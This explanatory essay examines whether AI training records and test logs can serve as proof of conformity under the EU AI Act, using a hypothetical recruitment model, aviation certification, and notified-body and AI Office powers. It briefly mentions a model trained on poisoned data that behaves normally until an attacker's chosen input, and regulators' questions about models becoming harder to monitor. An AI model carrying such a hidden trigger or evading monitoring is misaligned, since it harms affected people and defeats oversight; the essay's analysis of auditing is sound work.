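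The 88 percent figure assumes that the results are independent. If the team uses the same 700 applications every time, the scores tend to rise and fall together, and a pass by luck alone is less likely. But the team can then see which applications the model got wrong and adjust the next version to suit them. That can raise the chance of a pass well above 88 percent without making the model any better for new applicants.

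Engineers try different settings to improve a model and naturally regard the failed versions as drafts, so this can happen without anyone being dishonest.

### From the training run to the system in use

Even with all twenty runs on file, an auditor cannot calculate from the data and settings what a model will do with a new input. Someone has to run the model to find out. The figures developers use to track training are only a rough guide. One of the most common is pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, the first stage of training. But it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

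The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists examples from Kaplan's post, with scores on an index of general capability. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). An auditor who used accurate pre-training records to rank the two OpenAI models by capability would have put them in the wrong order.

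More detailed records would narrow this gap but not close it. The developers of the AIBoMGen platform admit that a record of poisoned data can be perfectly accurate. A model trained on that data may behave normally until it receives the input an attacker has chosen.

Test results record behaviour only on the test. Zhao and colleagues reran a benchmark for rules that detect AI agents with more permissions than their tasks need. The output matched the earlier one byte for byte, so the record was about as good as it could be. The score ran from 0 to 1 and fell with both misses and false alarms. A set of five rules scored 0.654 overall, while flagging every agent without examining it scored 0.601. The set's score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, depending on where the examples came from. On one group of examples, a rule that looked only at the order in which a file listed things scored 1.000 because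 of how the data was assembled. None of these results shows how well the rules would work on a new company's agents.

Training records also don't show how the larger system around a model prepares its inputs or how people use its outputs. The recruitment model might score applications well, but the customer's software might cut off the second page of every CV before passing it on. Or the recruiters might look only at the ten highest scores, although the company tested the model as a way of removing clearly unqualified applicants.

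*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) examines how auditors deal with such failures between components. It cites research by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57 percent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 percent the full system. From 4,259 documents, Davis, Martin and Moon found 58 on audits that cover the connections between components, and about two-thirds of those proposed or described a method without applying it. Their search ended in 2024, so they will have missed newer work, but an auditor who wants to audit more than the model has few tried methods to choose from.

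Training records describe a model up to its release, so they don't show what changes afterward. The customer may connect the model to other software, or the applicants may change. When the economy turns and engineers start applying for jobs in shops, a model trained on ten years of ordinary applications receives many that are unlike its training data. Paul and Nandy found that changes to a chatbot's document collection can be similarly damaging.

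### What aircraft certification asks of evidence

Aviation has a longer history of deciding when records are good enough. American and European authorities use the DO-178C standard for aircraft software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the standard's five levels, which depend on how much harm a failure could cause. At the highest level, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, developers must trace each requirement through the design to the source code and the tests, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts against the developer even if it works.

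The standard also requires evidence to be adequate, not just present. Evidence must demonstrate the property it is cited for, under the conditions where the claim applies. It must also agree with the other records and hold up under review by someone who did not produce it.

The company's file contains test report 05ad, which a pipeline produced automatically and which gives the recruitment model's accuracy as 84.2 percent. For the report to be adequate in the aviation sense, someone would also have to give a reviewer reasons to believe that the 5,000 test applications resemble those the customers will receive, that 84.2 percent is good enough for the purpose, and that the customers' software passes on complete CVs.

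Aviation also has rules for later changes, which require the applicant to prove that the old evidence still holds. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the software tools that developers rely on during certification. If neither a tool nor its surroundings change, its approval carries over. If only the surroundings change, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must analyse the effects and repeat the affected parts of the approval. An experiment tracker would record a library update as a new version number, but it would not show whether the old evidence still holds.

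By the same logic, the recording software should need approval before anyone relies on its output. A reviewer would probably have objected to MLflow's shortcut for evaluation datasets, which hashes ten rows of a test file.

The comparison with AI has limits. In ordinary software an engineer can point to the lines that carry out a requirement, but no particular parameter in a neural network corresponds to "treat older applicants fairly". CoDANN II, a report on neural networks that Zietsman quotes, concludes that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". According to Zietsman, the new aviation standard for AI, ED-324, will therefore replace the tracing of code with the tracing of data and models. It also asks for a full definition of the conditions in which the system may operate and for statistical limits on its performance. Lineage graphs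 could supply the first of these, but they do not define operating conditions or show that a system stays within its limits. (Zietsman's paper also promotes a framework of its own for AI policy documents, so its complaints about gaps in other people's rules deserve some caution. Its account of the aviation standards does not depend on them.)

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019 despite strict rules, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration, since the company changed the control software without adequate review and the pilots had no training for the errors that followed. They draw from aviation practice the principle that a requirement for the whole system needs a test of the whole system, which applies equally to AI.

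### Logging every run

A company can address the problem of repeated runs by logging every run, including the failures, and fixing the test and the threshold before the first one. An auditor who sees all twenty runs can keep the chance of a flawed model passing at least once to 10 percent by demanding a stricter threshold, one that such a model would meet only about 0.5 percent of the time in each independent run. Or the company can test its best model once more on fresh applications, where a flawed model again has only a 10 percent chance of passing.

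A larger test file helps even more. With 5,000 applications instead of 700, a model whose real accuracy is 78 percent reaches 80 percent only about three times in 10,000, and the chance that at least one of twenty attempts does so is still less than 1 percent. Scores for separate groups are less certain. If 700 of the 5,000 applicants are over 55, the score for that group is as uncertain as the overall score in the smaller test.

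These measures deal with honest selection, provided that the log includes every run. How easily a run can be left out depends on the size of the model. Training a large language model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so an unrecorded run would leave a gap in any record of how the chips were used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how developers divide up their computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. The aim is to show how fast AI is advancing, but the same access would make a large run harder to hide. But an engineer can train a recruitment model on 40,000 rows in minutes on a laptop, try it on the test file, and start the official log the next day.

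If an outside party holds the test data and the company never sees it, the company cannot tune its model to that data. The company still chooses the metric unless the outside party does that too.

Full access does not guarantee a clear answer either. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic's internal evidence to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Even to those who saw it, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Whether AI speeds up research is a harder question than whether a model meets an accuracy threshold, but it is closer to the broad questions that regulators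 ask, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Logging cannot show how well a system will work on cases unlike those it was tested on. The recruitment company could record all twenty runs, fix its threshold in January and pass a test on a fresh file that an outsider had kept sealed. But if every application in that file came from office workers, the company could still sell hospitals a model that ranks nurses badly. The company, the hospital or an authority with the legal power to test the system would have to try it on nurses' applications to find out.

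## Does the law accept these records as proof of conformity?

The AI Act does not treat any training record as proof that a system meets the legal requirements. It requires the provider to keep documentation, and it lets certain outsiders question that documentation, test the system and, as a last resort, look inside the model. Whether outsiders make any of these checks before the system goes on sale depends mostly on what the system is for.

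Article 43 sets out two procedures for conformity assessment. Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider assesses itself. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical file. The European Parliament and Council amended part of Article 43 in 2026 but did not change either annex.

### Self-assessment under Annex VI

Internal control applies to points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice. The company with the recruitment model therefore assesses its own system. It has to check three things:

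- that its quality management system meets Article 17;
- that the system, as the technical file describes it, meets the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data and accuracy;
- that the way it designed and developed the system, and the way it monitors the system after release, match the file.

Training records help most with the last check. Suppose a company writes in its file that its team tested the model on applicants over 55 before choosing the final checkpoint, but the first such test in the experiment tracker is dated three weeks after the choice. The company then has to correct the file or repeat the selection.

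The company then signs the EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking that European law requires on many products, and enters the system in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to read the technical file first. The Commission can extend the Annex VII procedure to these systems by a delegated act (which amends details of a law), and the 2026 amendment kept that power.

Retraining can require a new conformity assessment if it substantially modifies the system. Changes that the provider planned in the first assessment and described in the file do not count as substantial modifications. If the recruitment company retrains every month, it can describe the method in advance and set limits, such as a minimum accuracy of 82 percent. Its training records would then show whether each new version stayed within those limits.

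### When a notified body has to take part

Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition at a distance, can currently require a notified body. Providers of these systems may still choose internal control if they have applied harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements, or common specifications that the Commission can issue instead. Almost none of the necessary standards exist yet. Unless that changes before December 2027, a provider of face recognition will need a notified body.

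For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law. The 2026 amendment clarified that this procedure also applies when a system falls under both annexes. The original text applied only parts of Annex VII to these products, mainly the notified body's powers over data, tests and models. The amendment also requires the body to assess the quality management system and audit it periodically afterwards.

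Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. As more standards appear, compliance will become easier to show, and more providers will be able to sell a system without an outsider having read its file.

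Notified bodies that already assess medical devices or other products may assess the AI in those products if authorities have checked the bodies' independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for these products begin.

### What a notified body can demand

Annex VII lets the notified body go further in stages. The right-hand column of the table is not part of the law.

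| What the notified body can do | Condition | Where training records help |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the technical file | Always | Links from each statement to the run or test behind it |
| See the training, validation and testing data in full, remotely if appropriate | Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires | Hashes that identify the right files |
| Demand more evidence or further tests | Where it needs them for a proper assessment | Archived checkpoints and code, so that the provider can run a new test on the same model |
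| Carry out its own tests | If the provider's tests do not satisfy it | A list of the data the model has already seen |
| Inspect the model, including its parameters | On a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient | A hash that shows whether this is the model the provider tested |

Suppose a company sells software that recognises banned football fans at stadium gates, and its file reports false matches for 1 percent of visitors. The notified body opens the test data, finds that nine in ten of the photographs show men, and asks for separate results for women. The company adds photographs of women to the test data and gets a surprisingly good result, but the lineage graph shows that this is because the same women appear in the training data. The notified body then runs its own test with new faces.

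The training records in this example were accurate and gave the notified body a reason to distrust the result, but only the new test could measure the true error rate for women.

The law makes inspection of the model the last step to protect trade secrets. This order does little to hinder evaluators, because a notified body can run the model on well-chosen inputs earlier and will usually learn more from that than from reading its parameters.

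If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for systems in Annex III and up to five for regulated products. If it fails because of its training data, the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data. The provider must then retrain the system, not just describe the same data better, before applying again.

### After the system is on sale

Market surveillance authorities check products that are already on the market. Such an authority may well be the first outsider to read the recruitment company's technical file, perhaps after a rejected applicant complains.

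Under Article 74, providers must give these authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. An authority can also demand the source code if it needs the code to assess conformity and if testing and checking the data and documents have not been enough. Annex VII likewise starts with the documents but allows further checks.

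Authorities have a right to see the data, but Article 18 does not list datasets among the records that providers must keep. An authority that asks for the 40,000 training applications in the sixth year may therefore find that the company has deleted them, perhaps because data protection law required it.

Other articles also cover bad systems with good paperwork. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can ask for a technical test if the documentation is not enough to determine whether someone's rights were infringed. Under Article 82, an authority that finds a system compliant but still dangerous must require the company to deal with the risk, even if the company has a complete file, a valid certificate and accurate training logs.

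A company that answers a notified body or an authority with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, such as a false record, risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower figure applies, so a recruitment company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €100,000. Breaking the high-risk duties carries a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover. A company with a serious breach to hide might therefore be tempted to risk the smaller fine, although it could face both if the authority found out.

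The 2026 amendment made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include regulated products and critical infrastructure. For example, if the developer of a large language model sold a recruitment tool built on that model, the AI Office would supervise the tool.

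Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records in any medium, and ask staff to explain them. They can also order a company to keep all the data and documents they need. This partly closes the gap in Article 18, but an order cannot recover what the company has already deleted. A company that refuses to cooperate can face penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day. The office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine.

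### What the first harmonised standard covers

A harmonised standard is the closest thing in the Act to an accepted form of proof. Under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The provider does not have to argue separately that its method is good enough, but an authority can still show that the system falls short.

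The presumption of conformity comes from following the standard, and a training record is only evidence that the provider did so. If a standard required a comparison of error rates between age groups, for example, a dated test report could show that the provider made the comparison. The report would not create the presumption by itself, even with a valid signature.

The first standard under the Act is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it became applicable on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

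Standards of this kind have an Annex ZA, a table that matches their clauses to the law. In CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), the table lists Article 17(1), the first sentence of Article 11(1), and Article 72 on monitoring after release. The list in the adopted standard is the one that counts, and it may be shorter, but the draft's coverage is already narrow.

The first sentence of Article 11(1) covers only when the provider must write and update the technical file. The next part of the article sets out what the file must demonstrate and contain, but the draft does not cover that part. A company could therefore be presumed to have written its file on time, but the presumption would not extend to whether the file is complete or correct.

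The draft also leaves out the central requirements for the system itself:

- risk management (Article 9);
- data quality and bias (Article 10);
- logs of the system's operation (Article 12);
- information for users and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14);
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

It also marks Article 17(2), which lets small companies scale their quality management to their size, as not covered. A company with 40 employees therefore gets no presumption that its simpler system is enough.

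Even the presumption for Article 17 is debatable. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) provides a presumption only for the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15), and Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's request for the standards likewise refers to Articles 9 to 15. On a literal reading, the standard's legal effect might be limited to that one sentence about the technical file.

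However, according to the draft standard, the presumption of conformity covers everything in its table, and the 2026 amendment added a passage to Article 40 that mentions a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together. The lawmakers evidently thought that standards could cover both sections. This reading seems more sensible, since otherwise the Commission would have asked for a quality management standard with almost no legal effect, but the lawmakers did not correct the first paragraph of Article 40.

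BSI, the British standards body, advertised the standard as providing a "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* makes a weaker claim, describing a clearer route to showing conformity, especially with Article 17. A customer who read only BSI's announcement might wrongly conclude that someone had checked the accuracy of the supplier's model.

The draft defines "documented information", which includes evidence of compliance, as information in any format and from any source, so a log that software writes during training can count as much as a signed paper form. The draft also defines verification as confirmation through "objective evidence", which can come from an inspection, an alternative calculation or a review of documents.

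### The standards still to come

As of 21 October 2026, all the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development, according to the European Parliament's research briefing. The table shows the main ones, as listed in the 2025 draft.

| Subject | Standard | Part of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Article 9 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | Article 10 |
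| Bias | prEN 18283 | Article 10, through the dataset standard |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Articles 12 to 14 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Article 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Article 15 |

The dataset standard matters most for training records. If it specifies what a provider must record about the origin and cleaning of its data, toolmakers will know what their tools must record, and a pipeline that produces those records will help a provider earn the presumption of conformity with much of Article 10. Until it does, each provider has to decide how much detail is enough and be ready to defend that decision.

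Another standard, ISO/IEC 24970, deals with logging, but the draft describes it as covering events during a system's operation. This fits the view that Article 12 does not cover training logs. No standard on the list is devoted to records of training runs.

How these standards are developed is also in dispute. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because the people who write a standard on bias or accuracy will in practice decide what a vague word such as "appropriate" requires.

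### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Code of Practice

Many companies hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not published a reference to it as a harmonised standard. A certificate shows that an auditor found the company's management procedures in order, but it does not show that a particular model meets Article 10 or 15.

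The work done for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful. The draft of EN 18286 matches its own chapters on leadership, planning, staff and documents to chapters in ISO/IEC 42001. It lists no counterpart for its clause on a strategy for legal compliance, or for its chapter on operation, which includes suppliers, changes to the system and the reporting of serious incidents. A certified company can expect to do most of its extra work in these two areas.

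No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one. Providers can instead rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model.

The 2026 amendment describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and rules out a presumption of conformity. This makes the Code legally different from a harmonised standard, although the Commission presents it as a comparable practical tool. A provider that has signed the Code can point to it to demonstrate compliance, while one that has not must show that its own method is adequate. The AI Office can ask either provider for the evidence.

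### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the AI Office sent providers a "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, supervision had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the office now expected providers to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their safety duties.

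Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, to report what the Commission wanted to know about AI developers' safety practices.

| Who received questions | What the Commission asked about |
|---|---|
| Some developers of the most advanced models | Protection against theft of the model by people or by AI; access for outside evaluators; how the company handles outside safety recommendations; how it monitors use after release |
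| More than 30 AI companies | How they comply with EU copyright rules |

Virkkunen did not name the companies. Some developers received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries.

Accounts differ on what happens to a company that does not answer a request from the Commission. Euractiv reports that the Commission sends a second request and can impose a fine if that also fails. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that refusing a request is itself punishable. The Act lists failure to comply with a request among the grounds for a fine, so the second request may be a matter of procedure.

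*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter, dated 24 November, mentions no fine or finding of a breach.

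Few of these questions concern the records a training pipeline produces. A tracker can show which data a model was trained on, which helps with copyright, but not how well a company protects its model from theft. If the answers do not satisfy the AI Office, it can evaluate the model itself. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers in order: to obtain documents, to evaluate a model, with access to it if necessary, to order changes, and to impose fines. The sequence for general-purpose models is thus much the same as for high-risk systems, with documents first and tests if the documents are insufficient.

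### Should regulators accept machine-readable evidence?

The Act does not forbid providers to submit evidence as structured data, and several of its rules favour this. Notified bodies and authorities can examine datasets through a programming interface. Since the 2026 amendment, bodies that protect fundamental rights are entitled to receive documentation from market surveillance authorities in a "machine-readable format". This is much easier for an authority to supply if providers have sent it structured data rather than scanned pages.

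No rule requires an authority to accept a particular format such as OSCAL. Article 11 requires the technical file to be clear as well as comprehensive, and a lineage graph with 100,000 entries and no explanation would not meet that requirement. The simplified form for smaller companies is the only one that notified bodies must accept, and accepting it does not mean agreeing with its contents.

The best case for machine-readable evidence is that authorities are short of people. 高 reports that by March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was in August 2025. Suppose one inspector is responsible for 500 recruitment systems, each with a 20-page file. Reading all the files would take months. If they shared a format, a program could find every system that its provider had tested on fewer than 100 people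 over 55, and the inspector could start with those.

Structured records would also let an authority compare hashes automatically and ask for an explanation when the model in use is not the one in the test report. With such records, providers could answer a request in a day.

The opposite view is that accepting such evidence would reward record-keeping over safety. One recruitment company might have complete, signed logs for a model that ranks older applicants badly, while another has a much better model but lost half its training records when an engineer left. An authority can establish the second company's failing in an afternoon, and under the Act it can respond to missing technical documentation without first showing that the system poses a risk. To find the first company's failing, it has to obtain suitable applications, run the model and defend its choice of test.

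Authorities with few staff will tend to pursue the easier cases, and companies will notice which failings lead to enforcement. The order of the new rules adds to this problem, because the first harmonised standard covers a company's procedures, while those on data and accuracy are still unfinished. In August, the AI Office chose which companies to question about copyright partly by looking for missing summaries. This is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't assess the summaries that exist.

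Three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers make a related complaint about general-purpose models in an open letter. According to Uuk's summary, they say the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results. (Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.) Such checks would still depend on records, because nobody can verify a claim about computing power without some record of how the company used its chips.

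The danger is greatest where a complete set of records replaces a test. An authority could reduce it by using structured records to choose which systems to examine, and by also testing some systems whose records look perfect. If companies know that one in twenty well-documented systems will face an independent test each year, they cannot count on good logs alone to protect a bad model. The Act already lets authorities run such tests but does not require them to test a fixed share of the systems on the market.
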